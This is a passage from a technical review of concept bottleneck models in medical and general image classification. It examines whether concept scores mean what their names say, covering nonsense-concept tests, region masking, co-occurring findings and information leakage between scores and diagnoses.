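A "spiculation" score can match radiologists' labels and still depend on something that usually accompanies spikes, such as the nodule's size. Diagnostic accuracy is even weaker evidence of what a score measures. Researchers can get better evidence by replacing the concept names with nonsense and checking whether the network performs worse, or by finding which part of the image a score depends on.

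### Bottlenecks made of nonsense

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built label-free bottlenecks, which take their concepts from text, for everyday photographs in 100 categories. They used three lists of concepts: a sensible one that the language model GPT-3 had written from the category names, one of words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law, such as "magistrate" and "emperors", and one of 2,500 random strings of letters, such as "gsankm".

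A linear bottleneck using the Roman law terms or the random strings still classified more than 85% of the photographs correctly. It got 88% right with GPT-3's concepts, and an ordinary linear classifier with the same image features got 91%. The nonsense bottlenecks also produced the usual explanations, which list the five concepts that contributed most to a prediction. One such list was "jurisprudentes", "fifth", "record", "links" and "handle".

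The reason is the one that applies to any weighted sum of phrase similarities: two linear steps in a row amount to one. Let h be the features of an image, W_c the matrix whose rows are the concept directions (one weight per feature), and W_f the weights of the last layer. The bottleneck computes

W_f (W_c h) = (W_f W_c) h = W h

where W is an ordinary linear classifier. Conversely, the bottleneck can reproduce a given classifier W exactly if every row of W lies in the span of the concept directions, meaning that it is some weighted sum of them. The weights in those sums become the entries of W_f.

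Take an image with just two features, h₁ and h₂, and an ordinary classifier with the weights (3, 1), which computes 3h₁ + h₂. Let the concept "gsankm" have the direction (1, 1) and the concept "qkfns" the direction (1, −1). If the last layer gives them the weights 2 and 1, the bottleneck computes

2(h₁ + h₂) + 1(h₁ − h₂) = 3h₁ + h₂

For an image with the features (2, 1), the concept scores are 3 and 1, and both versions give 7. Renaming the two concepts "spiculation" and "lobulation" would not change any of these numbers. But with "gsankm" alone, the bottleneck could only give both features equal weight, so it could not reproduce the classifier (3, 1).

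A linear bottleneck's accuracy therefore depends on how many different directions the concept list supplies, whatever the words mean. If the network has 2,048 features, the list must supply 2,048 independent directions to allow every possible linear classifier, but far fewer are enough in practice. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which bottlenecks built from random words matched ordinary accuracy once they had about half as many concepts as features.

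Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, offer a reason: the features of real images probably fill only a small part of the space available to them. If the features lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, m random directions are enough to recover them exactly. On another set of photographs in 100 categories, the accuracy of their bottlenecks rose with the number of random directions, and real concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random directions.

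A short list of expert concepts, such as the ten in Koh and colleagues' knee experiment, allows much less of this than hundreds of generated phrases do. The knee network also used many non-linear layers to learn its scores from radiologists' labels.

Random words had already matched meaningful ones in a simpler setting. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with a phrase for each category. Other researchers had added descriptions from GPT-3, such as "a round shape" for a waffle, and averaged the similarities, which raised average accuracy over eight datasets from 57.3% to 58.6%. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced the descriptions with random words and characters, a method called WaffleCLIP, and also got 58.6%.

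The linear collapse can't be the cause, because WaffleCLIP doesn't learn weights for its random words. Averaging over many variants of a phrase seems to give a steadier estimate of what the category name itself refers to. Some added meaning did help, since the average rose to 59.5% when Roth and colleagues also supplied a dataset's general topic, such as "food" or "bird".

### Do the proposed fixes restore meaning?

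Tapli and colleagues propose a non-linear concept layer that computes the scores with two linear layers separated by a ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The ReLU prevents the last layer from merging with the layers before it into a single matrix. With GPT-3's concepts, accuracy fell from 88% to 82%, and with irrelevant concepts it was roughly 25 points lower still. Training the last layer to imitate an ordinary classifier raised accuracy with GPT-3's concepts to nearly 86%.

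Accuracy now depends on the concept list, which is an improvement. But the version with nonsense concepts still classifies more than half of the photographs correctly, while guessing would get 1% right. A drop in accuracy with nonsense concepts also doesn't show that each sensible concept has the right score. If a knee network scored bone spurs under the name "sclerosis" and sclerosis under the name "bone spurs", its accuracy would be the same as with the correct names, with or without a ReLU.

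The choice of non-linearity also matters. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that their reconstruction still works when each score passes through a reversible function such as tanh, because a flexible enough last part of the model can undo the function and then solve for the original features as before.

Tapli and colleagues also suggest checking a concept list before training. For each image, they take the 100 concepts with the highest scores, convert the scores into shares pₖ that add up to 1, and compute the entropy:

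H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is low when a few concepts dominate and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 have equal shares. With one vision-language model, GPT-3's list averaged 3.66, the Roman law terms 4.50 and the random strings 4.57. With CLIP, however, GPT-3's list and the Roman law terms were almost the same, at 4.479 and 4.480. Anyone using this check on medical images would first have to find a vision-language model for which it works.

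Another proposal is to limit how many concepts each decision may use. Rebuilding a classifier out of random directions takes many of them, so a strict limit ought to prevent it. De Santis and colleagues define a concept's contribution as the absolute value of its score times its weight. They count the fewest concepts that together make up at least 95% of the total. If the contributions are 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the top two reach 90% and the top three 96%, so the count is three. Developers can make the last layer sparser until the average count is low enough.

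To save computing time, some methods use a common shortcut for labeling bird photographs: they assign each concept to certain species in advance and look for it only in pictures of those species. With these labels, a network using random words as concepts matched the accuracy of an ordinary one even under the limit, with only one or two concepts per prediction. If "gsankm" is marked as present only in pictures of cardinals, a network that learns "gsankm" has learned to recognize cardinals. A skin dataset would have the same fault if software looked for a blue-white veil only in melanomas.

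When De Santis and colleagues had every concept labelled across all species, accuracy fell with both real and random concepts, though real ones did slightly better under a strict limit. Their own method finds concepts inside a trained network and has a language model name them. It clearly beat random words with three to five concepts per decision, but the advantage largely disappeared from about ten upwards. Their version for skin lesions was 72.8% accurate with five concepts per decision, compared with 79.4% for the ordinary network. They compared the method with random words only on birds.

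A limit doesn't guarantee that the concepts it keeps are relevant, either. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) examines a linear bottleneck with about ten concepts per category, trained on photographs in ten categories. Setting 13 plainly irrelevant concepts to zero cut its accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%. The paper's own non-linear design had selected five irrelevant concepts, and removing those lowered its accuracy by only about one point. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) splits the decision into a hierarchy of smaller bottlenecks, which limits how freely the network can combine concepts. With random concepts, it still reached 75% accuracy on ten categories.

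These fixes make nonsense concepts less effective, but they mostly restore sensitivity to the concept list as a whole. A developer who wants to know whether a particular score measures the concept it is named after has to test that score.

### Replacing the last layer with the correct rule

Schmalwasser and colleagues found a way to do this when the correct rule from concepts to answers is known. They used drawings of 36 kinds of object, each defined by a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. They trained concept scores in several ways, then compared a last layer that had learned from those scores with one that applied the correct rule.

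| Source of the concept scores | Accuracy with the learned last layer | Accuracy with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels on the same kind of drawing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same labels with 25% random errors | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Correct labels on abstract patterns | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Labels from DINOv3, an image model | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Labels from CLIP | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 1.00 | 0.04 |

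The learned last layer was almost perfect every time, because it could learn which wrong scores went with which object. The correct rule has no such freedom, and with Grounding DINO's labels it did barely better than guessing, which gives 0.03. (The detector's training images were natural photographs, so plain shapes on a white background were unfamiliar to it. Medical scans are unlike natural photographs too.)

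Random labelling errors did almost no harm because they largely cancelled out in training. But if a labelling model marks "boat" whenever it detects water, the errors are systematic and don't cancel out, so the "boat" score will measure water instead. This matters for methods such as KnoBo, which take their labels from a language model, because an average error rate doesn't show whether the errors are random or systematic.

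The abstract patterns illustrate a different problem. Scores trained on them were right 98% of the time on other patterns but only 77% of the time on the drawings. The lung nodule scores of Tushar and colleagues made a similar move between datasets. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest a warning sign that needs no concept labels for the new images. A researcher trains a classifier to tell the two datasets apart, records its error rate ε, and computes

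d = 2(1 − 2ε)

The value of d ranges from 0, when the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5), to 2, when it never makes a mistake. Across the sets of drawings, d had a correlation above 0.9 with the errors in the concept scores after the move.

Few diagnoses follow an exact rule, but the knee grade nearly does. Koh and colleagues' independent bottleneck is a rough medical version of this test, because its last part was never trained on the network's own scores. Its good results suggest that those scores at least roughly measured what the labels described.

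### Which part of the image does a score depend on?

A score for the pattern on a bird's wing should depend on the wing. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, 2021) trained concept bottleneck models on Koh and colleagues' bird photographs and made heatmaps for single concept scores instead of the final answer. The heatmap for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, whether they had trained the two parts of the model jointly or independently. For "leg colour", none of their three heatmap methods highlighted the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports similar results with another heatmap method, including models in which the bird's eye affected the scores for many unrelated concepts.

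This evidence consists of example pictures. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspect that heatmap methods may be poorly suited to concept scores. They also studied knee X-rays, but only to test how well a single score predicts the grade, so their maps don't show whether a "bone spur" score depends on the spur.

Blacking out part of the image avoids the need for a heatmap. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, measured how far each concept score gⱼ moved when they did this:

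effect = |gⱼ(image with a region blacked out) − gⱼ(original image)|

They compared how much a concept's score changed when they blacked out the concept's own region with how much it changed when they blacked out an unrelated concept's region. If the score depends on the right region, the first change should be large and the second close to zero.

| Images | Bottleneck | Own region blacked out | Unrelated region blacked out |
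|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | Standard | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes | Standard | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds | Standard | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 |

For birds, it made almost no difference which region the researchers blacked out. In one example, the score for tail colour stayed the same when the tail was covered, presumably because the network inferred the colour from the rest of the bird. Filling the regions with an average colour gave similar results, so the black patches probably weren't the cause.

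The simple shapes were a much easier case because each position held a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so a shape on the left gave no clue to the one on the right. The networks did well on the masking test here. But when Raman and colleagues used an optimization method to find the most disruptive changes outside a concept's region, they could shift the scores of their deepest networks by more than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The altered images may not look like real photographs, but the result shows that even a network with perfect concept accuracy, trained on data without shortcuts, can depend on pixels unrelated to the concept.

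### Findings that occur together

The usual reason for a score to come from the wrong place is that two findings appeared together in the training images. Consider a pleural effusion and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). The fluid around the lung often compresses it, so one X-ray frequently shows both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital has 1,000 X-rays:

| | Atelectasis | No atelectasis |
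|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 270 | 30 |
| No effusion | 70 | 630 |

A network that detects only the fluid, and reports it as both effusion and atelectasis, gets "atelectasis" right in 900 of the 1,000 cases. It would do well on an ordinary accuracy test, but it would miss all 70 patients who have a collapsed lung without fluid and report a collapse in the 30 who have only fluid. Even when it correctly reported atelectasis, it would be doing so because it had detected the effusion.

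Raman and colleagues prove more generally that if enough other concepts strongly predict a given concept, there is a low-error predictor of it that never uses the concept itself. Training on images that cover more combinations of concepts may help. In their experiments, the more combinations the training images covered, the less a score varied between images with the same true label.

In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) tested the remedy with pictures of playing cards. Each picture showed three cards, the concepts were the individual cards, and the task was to name the poker hand. In two versions of the dataset, the cards appeared in many combinations. In a third, every example of a hand had the same three cards, so the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together.

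All three versions produced concept scores that were more than 99.9% accurate, but their heatmaps differed. When the combinations varied, most concepts had 70% to 80% of their positive relevance (the evidence in favour of the concept) on the correct card. A network trained without concept labels had 30% to 40% there, close to the third expected from an even spread. When the combinations were fixed, most cards scored poorly on this measure, and the heatmaps for the three hearts did not distinguish between them. The four of clubs, which appeared in two different hands, scored much better.

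The bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used have the same weakness as the fixed hands. Every bird of a species has the same concept labels, so a picture has a label for tail colour even when the tail is out of the frame. Radiologists' labels usually describe the individual patient, which gives medical bottleneck models a better chance of learning the concepts their scores are named after.

Furby and colleagues then used CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, with 13 findings as concepts. Software had extracted the training labels from radiology reports, and the researchers counted a finding as present if the software had marked it uncertain. They compared the network's heatmaps with outlines that two radiologists had drawn.

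The maps for different findings in the same X-ray did look different, and several fell inside the outlines. But even for the best findings, the average share of positive relevance inside the outline was below 40%. The share of negative relevance (evidence against the finding) inside it was nearly the same, whereas in the good playing-card networks most negative relevance fell on the other cards. These shares are also hard to judge without the size of each outline, since a map spread evenly over the chest would have a large share inside the outline of an enlarged heart but a small share inside that of a small lesion.

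Furby and colleagues also made versions of the collection in which the same three, four or five findings always occurred together. After training on these versions, the network's maps for those findings highlighted similar areas. For lung opacity, this network put more relevance inside the outline than the one trained on varied labels did. Furby and colleagues suggest that it may have used the opacity to predict all the findings, which would make the opacity map more accurate and the other maps less accurate. A good map for one concept can therefore be misleading unless the maps for the concepts that occur with it are different.

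A developer can check for this problem before training by counting how often each pair of findings occurs together. If nearly every image with finding A also has finding B, a network can't learn to tell them apart from the labels, and the developer needs to add images that have only one of the two. Such images may be hard to get for rare findings.

### Tying concepts to regions and measuring tools

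Some recent designs try to account for where a concept appears in the image. *Show and Tell* (2025) presents a spatially aware bottleneck for everyday photographs and birds. Besides a user study, the paper reports a check of the three highest-scoring images for each of five concepts picked at random from each dataset. The images matched the names well. This is a fairly weak test, because a medical classifier's top three images for "atelectasis" might well show a collapsed lung even if the network was responding to fluid.

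Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, locate medical concepts by changing the image. Their method, called GenCBM, begins with a generator, a network that produces realistic skin photographs or chest X-rays from a list of numbers. A second network converts a real image into such a list, and the concept scores are weighted sums of the numbers in it. To find the evidence for an atypical pigment network, say, the method goes through these steps:

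1. Shift the numbers in the direction that raises or lowers the pigment-network score.
2. Generate the altered image and subtract the unaltered reconstruction from it.
3. Keep roughly the 5% of pixels that changed most, ignoring very faint changes.
4. Repeat this with shifts of different sizes, and mark the pixels that turn up at least five times.

A doctor sees what the network would count as more or less of the finding, which is much more specific than a coloured patch. Fang and colleagues point out that a large shift can also change features correlated with the concept, so the shifts have to be small. But if the concept's direction already mixes two findings that often occur together, even a small shift will alter both.

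GenCBM's concept scores were about as accurate as those of the best existing methods. On 3,611 skin images with seven melanoma concepts, its average F1 score was 0.63, the same as that of the dermatologist-like network, which was trained on dermatologists' markings of each feature's location. On CheXpert's chest X-rays, it was 0.39, the same as for a standard concept bottleneck, so there the method shows where weak concept scores come from but doesn't make them more accurate.

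Fang and colleagues judged the locations from a small number of example images, in which GenCBM's regions look smaller and more distinct than those of the older methods. They did not measure how much these regions overlap with the dermatologists' markings that come with the skin dataset, so the claim that GenCBM finds the right regions is based only on those images.

A tool bottleneck instead computes the diagnosis from the output of separate measuring programs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding*, assembled 12 such tools. Five describe cell nuclei in microscope images, including their outlines, centres and types. The other seven are for skin images and, for example, trace the edge of a lesion, mark its pigment network and pick out brown areas. A medical vision-language model chooses three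 tools for each image. Their outputs become maps with the same layout as the image, and a neural network computes the diagnosis from those maps alone.

The tools stay frozen while this last network learns, so training on the diagnosis can't gradually change what the pigment-network map shows, the way it can change what the scores measure in a joint concept bottleneck. The table compares the results with an ordinary image network's.

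| Task | Measure | Tool bottleneck | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour or normal tissue in lymph nodes | Accuracy | 92.3% | 88.6% |
| Benign or malignant skin lesion | AUROC | 0.775 | 0.784 |
| Melanocytic or other skin lesion | AUROC | 0.917 | 0.912 |

Melanocytic lesions, which include moles and melanomas, grow from pigment-producing cells. Replacing the raw image with named maps barely reduced performance on these tasks, and improved it on the lymph nodes. It also helped when labelled images were scarce. With only four labelled tissue images, accuracy was about 64%, compared with 57% for the ordinary network.

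Liu and colleagues then removed one tool at a time. For tissue, removing the outlines of the nuclei hurt performance most. For skin, the important tools were those marking the lesion's edge, the pigment network and the brown areas, which fits what dermatologists look for. But it is hard to tell how much each tissue tool matters, because all five maps come from the same program and overlap heavily. If the centres of the nuclei are missing, for example, the last network can recover them from the outlines.

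The last network is also harder to follow than a weighted sum of ten scores. A map of a lesion's edge contains its size, shape and position, and the prediction could depend on any of these, even though the map is only named "lesion segmentation". The name can also mislead if the tool behind it is inaccurate, as with the unreliable spur grades in Irfan and colleagues' knee system. But a tool bottleneck does give doctors a map they can lay over the image to check whether the marked pigment network is really there.

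### Which tests have used medical images?

The most damaging results come from everyday photographs, birds and drawings:

| Test | Studies | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense concepts | Tapli, Schmalwasser, De Santis, Roth, and their colleagues | Everyday photographs and birds; Roth's also included satellite images |
| Correct rule as the last layer | Schmalwasser and colleagues | Drawings of simple objects |
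| Blacking out regions | Raman and colleagues | Simple shapes, everyday scenes, birds |
| Heatmaps compared with known regions | Furby and colleagues | Playing cards, chest X-rays |
| Generated changes to the image | Fang and colleagues | Skin lesions, chest X-rays |
| Removing one tool | Liu and colleagues | Lymph node tissue, skin lesions |

The algebra of the linear collapse also applies to medical images. How much accuracy a medical classifier would keep with a nonsense concept list is unknown, and depends on the number of concepts, the number of features and the difficulty of the diagnosis. Nie and colleagues' white blood cell bottleneck was almost perfectly accurate even though its scores matched their names poorly, which is a hint that a classifier could keep a lot.

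Replacing the concept list with random strings would settle whether a given system's concept scores mean what their names say, and it requires no expert labels. Developers of a label-free bottleneck for skin lesions could run the comparison in an afternoon. Blacking out regions takes more work because someone has to mark where each finding is. Dermatologists have already done this for the 3,611 skin images, and radiologists have done it for some of the X-rays in CheXpert.

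## Does other information pass through the concept scores?

A concept score can perfectly match the finding it is named after and still contain other information. A radiologist may label spiculation as yes or no, but a network outputs a number such as 0.83, and its exact value can vary with the size of the nodule, the make of the scanner or the diagnosis itself. Researchers call this leakage. A concept bottleneck model computes the diagnosis from the scores alone, but if the scores leak, the diagnosis depends on more than the listed findings. A doctor reading the scores might not realize this.

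### Counting the extra information

Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. The unit is the bit. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the uncertainty is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty.

Let Cᵢ be the true value of finding i, Ĉᵢ the network's score for it, and Y the diagnosis. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets out two forms of leakage. In task leakage, the score contains more information about the diagnosis than the finding does:

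I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

In leakage between concepts, the score for one finding contains more information about another finding than it should:

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

The right-hand side allows for findings that actually occur together. For example, a correct score for fluid around the lung will contain some information about lung collapse.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a disease that is present if a patient has either of two findings. Suppose the findings are independent and each occurs in half of all patients. The scores below are invented.

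| First finding | Second finding | Share of patients | Score for the first finding | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Either | 50% | 0.9 | Yes |
| Absent | Present | 25% | 0.4 | Yes |
| Absent | Absent | 25% | 0.1 | No |

The score always matches the true label for the first finding when rounded to yes or no, and its AUROC is 1. But it also separates patients who have only the second finding from those who have neither, so this score alone is enough to diagnose the disease.

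Three quarters of the patients have the disease, so the uncertainty about the diagnosis is 0.81 bits. Knowing the true value of the first finding determines the diagnosis for half of the patients and leaves the rest with an even chance of having the disease, so it removes 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. The score removes all 0.81 bits. It also contains half a bit of information about the second finding, while the true value of the first finding contains none.

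The last part of the network could use only this score and report disease whenever it is above 0.25. Without corrections, its diagnoses would always be right. Correcting the second finding's score would have no effect, and correcting the first's could make a diagnosis wrong. Suppose a patient has only the second finding, and the network has correctly classified the first as absent with a score of 0.4. If a doctor confirms that the first finding is absent and changes its score to 0, the network's diagnosis changes from disease, which was correct, to no disease.

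### How the extra information gets in

In joint training, which fits the concept scores and the diagnosis together, a network can reduce its diagnosis error by passing other information through the scores, which is called leakage. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a network that has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail", which don't distinguish the two. The network can score fur slightly higher than tail for cats and slightly lower for dogs, and its last part can then tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores.

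A rough calculation shows how little this leak can raise the concept error. Suppose the error of each prediction is −ln of the probability it gives to the correct answer, a standard choice. If the network scores fur at 0.95 for every animal, the concept error is 0.051. The last part can then only guess the species, for an error of 0.693. If the network scores fur at 0.95 for cats and 0.90 for dogs, the average concept error rises to 0.078. The last part can now tell the animals apart, and if it gives the right species a probability of 0.95, its error falls to 0.051. The leak raises the concept error by 0.027 and lowers the species error by 0.642, so it reduces the total error in joint training unless the weight λ on the concept error is above about 24. Koh and colleagues' main joint model for knees used a λ of 1.

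Sequential training removes this incentive because the network learns its concept scores before it learns the diagnosis, but leakage still happens. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the images, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and could not help with the task. A classifier that received the two scores still got 69% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

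This network had never been given an image of a four, so its "four" score can't have measured fours. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that such a score reflects how far an image lies from the network's boundary between yes and no, so it inevitably contains some information about where the image lies among all the others. The "four" score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the digit images differ from one another. An image's position along that direction is enough by itself to tell odd digits from even ones with 86% accuracy.

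They also tried concepts with no meaning. Each was a random plane through the space of possible images, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. The task was again to tell odd from even.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that received the pixels directly reached 99%. The scores approach that figure as the list grows. Bottlenecks built from random words similarly approach an ordinary classifier, although the networks here aren't linear. The yes-or-no values also improve, because the answers to enough meaningless questions describe an image fairly well.

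How much other information leaks through the concept scores depends on technical details that an explanation wouldn't mention, such as the range of the scores. In another artificial task, a classifier that received the true concepts was right 74.5% of the time, and one that received raw scores was right 95.9% of the time. Converting the scores to values between 0 and 1 lowered the second classifier's accuracy to 89.5%. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude from such results that even if a network's score for "increased tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease well, tremors themselves may not predict it in the data.

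### When a finding is missing from the list

A concept set is incomplete if the image contains information relevant to the diagnosis that the listed findings don't cover. Formally, I(Y; X | C) > 0, where Y is the diagnosis, X is the image, and C is all the listed findings. This means that someone who already knew every finding could still improve the diagnosis by looking at the image. Training for accuracy then favors a network that leaks this extra information through its concept scores.

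Mahinpei and colleagues built a small example with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer is "yes" if at least two of the concepts are "yes". They trained a joint bottleneck with labels for only two concepts. A classifier given the true values of those two reached an AUROC of 0.875. The bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two scores must have also carried information about the third concept. Each score did predict that concept, with an AUROC of about 0.75. Leakage was weaker when all three concepts were labelled, but each score still predicted the other two concepts with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67. The model's final classifier also gave the first concept more importance than it had in the true rule, so someone reading its weights would have inferred the wrong rule.

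Parisini and colleagues tested the effect of removing concepts on the diagnosis of skin lesions from photographs. A classifier given the true values of 18 concepts reached an accuracy of 99.9%, but only 84.0% with eight of them removed. A network could make up some or all of that loss by leaking other information through its concept scores, although this test doesn't show how much any network leaked. The 99.9% is unusually high, since it means that the concept labels almost determine the diagnosis. Real concept lists can be incomplete from the start, as in Ma and Gilhuijs's mammography data, where correcting every finding barely improved the diagnosis of masses. Their standard bottleneck also appears to leak, since it diagnosed masses fairly well from scores that hardly matched the findings they were named after.

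Havasi and colleagues propose a number for how complete a list is:

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

Completeness is 1 if the findings contain everything in the image that bears on the diagnosis, and 0 if they contain nothing relevant. Havasi and colleagues tested it on photographs of birds, and on hospital records from which a network predicted an early warning score, which nurses and doctors use to spot patients who are getting worse. In both cases completeness rose towards 1 as they added groups of concepts. For birds, adding concepts still improved the accuracy obtained from the true labels after completeness had reached 1. They attribute this to labels such as belly colour, which help to name the species even when the belly isn't visible in the photograph.

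### Measuring leakage in a finished network

Parisini and colleagues devised a score for each form of leakage, one for extra information about the diagnosis and one for extra information about other concepts. These scores strongly predicted how a network would respond to corrections, and were more reliable than earlier measures. The team also found substantial leakage in concept embedding models at every setting they tried. This design, which Espinosa Zarlenga and others introduced in 2022, represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single one.

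Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, take all the scores together and measure what they add to the true findings:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

To estimate this leakage, a researcher trains one classifier on the true findings and another on the true findings plus the concept scores, then takes the difference between their average errors. The error for each case is the negative log of the probability the classifier gave to the right answer. Makonnen and colleagues tested this method on artificial data with 30 known levels of leakage. The estimates generally fell as the true leakage fell, but how steadily they did so depended on the type of classifier. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for true leakage.

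The two approaches can disagree. In the example of the disease with two findings, the true findings determine the diagnosis, so the scores can't add anything and Makonnen and colleagues' measure is 0. The first score, judged on its own, leaks half a bit about the disease and half a bit about the second finding. Their measure therefore detects information from outside the list but misses information about one listed finding that leaks into another's score. This leakage between findings can be just as confusing for a doctor making a correction.

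Both approaches also need true concept values, and in medicine those are labels from experts who disagree. Suppose a network scores blue-white veils more accurately than the one dermatologist who labelled the test images. Its score will contain more information about melanoma than the label does, and both approaches will count the extra information as leakage.

### Remedies and what they cost

If the decimals carry the extra information, rounding the scores should remove it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the true concepts contain no information about the answer. Raw scores still gave high accuracy, and rounding reduced it to about 50%, as expected from chance. The paper also ran the network several times with random parts switched off, a common way to estimate uncertainty. Averaging the raw scores from those runs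 gave higher accuracy than averaging the rounded ones. The paper attributes the difference to leakage and recommends rounding the scores before averaging them.

Rounding the concept scores to yes or no can't remove information contained in the network's mistakes. If a network wrongly detects spiculation mostly in large nodules, its rounded scores still contain information about nodule size.

Havasi and colleagues compared bottlenecks with rounded and raw concept scores on their two tasks. The hospital records came from 17,289 patients. The researchers derived the 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", from the vital signs. A case counts towards concept accuracy only if the network gets every concept right.

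| Network | Hospital: all concepts right | Hospital: warning score right | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: species right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, joint training, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Raw scores, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Yes-or-no values | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes-or-no values, predicted in sequence | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

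The second bird network almost never got all 112 concepts right but named the species correctly in 82% of the photographs, so its list of concepts would be a poor explanation of why it chose a species.

Plain yes-or-no values lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on the hospital task. On birds, they lowered it by 3.2 points compared with the best raw-score network, which reached 82.7%. Havasi and colleagues recovered most of this by predicting the concepts one after another. Each prediction uses the image and the concepts already predicted, so the network can learn relationships such as fur and scales not going together. Predicting concepts this way made each pass through the training data about seven times slower on the hospital task. The bird comparison isn't quite even, because the yes-or-no networks trained for at least 150 passes, against 60 for the others, and had a more flexible last part.

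Corrections improved the yes-or-no networks on both tasks. The jointly trained raw-score networks quickly became less accurate as the researchers corrected more concepts, and they still made mistakes when every concept was right, because correcting a score deletes any other information that had leaked into it. However, corrections helped the joint bottleneck with a λ of 1 in the knee experiment.

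Both these concept lists were complete, so the small losses in the table come only from the difficulty of predicting the concepts. When a finding is missing from the list, a network that doesn't leak loses whatever that finding would have contributed, and better concept prediction can't recover it.

Adding a separate output for the missing information doesn't necessarily keep it out of the named scores. Mahinpei and colleagues gave their small bottleneck a third, unnamed output for the concept without labels. The output didn't reliably learn that concept, and the two named scores still predicted it with AUROCs of nearly 0.7. Forcing the scores to be uncorrelated didn't help either, since two numbers can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. For example, a number drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square exactly.

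Havasi and colleagues had more success with a side channel of yes-or-no values, 20 for the hospital task and 100 for birds, alongside named concepts that were also yes or no. With part of the concept list removed, this network was about as accurate as the leaky joint one. The extra information that the joint network had passed through the decimals of its concept scores seems to have gone through the side channel instead. Corrections worked nearly as well as in a network trained on the full list, whereas they changed no diagnosis in the side-channel network that Ali and colleagues tested on lung nodules.

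### The case for letting information through

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, and that developers should instead control where the extra information goes. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every finding that will matter. A network that uses only the listed concepts can't classify reptiles if "scales" isn't on the list. People want accurate predictions, so they won't use a strict bottleneck that is much less accurate.

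Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Espinosa Zarlenga assumes that the network's representation of each concept consists of a part C̄ᵢ, which a correction replaces, and a remainder Rᵢ, which it leaves unchanged. R stands for all the remainders together, and the subscript −i means every concept except i.

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders contain everything about the diagnosis that the image shows and the listed findings don't cover.
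- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The replaceable part adds as much about the diagnosis to the rest of the network's representation as the true finding adds to the other true findings.

To encourage this, training includes an extra error term. It replaces all the concept scores of a training image with their true values c, leaves the remainders as they are, and measures the error in the diagnosis:

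L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

Developers add L_int to the usual joint training error with a weight they choose. With no remainders, it amounts to the independent scheme of Koh and colleagues, in which the last part of the model learns from true concept values. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that, under certain assumptions, minimizing L_int produces sufficiency. There is no such proof for localisation, only the argument that networks tend to learn the simplest solution available, and that using each corrected value directly is simpler than storing the same information elsewhere.

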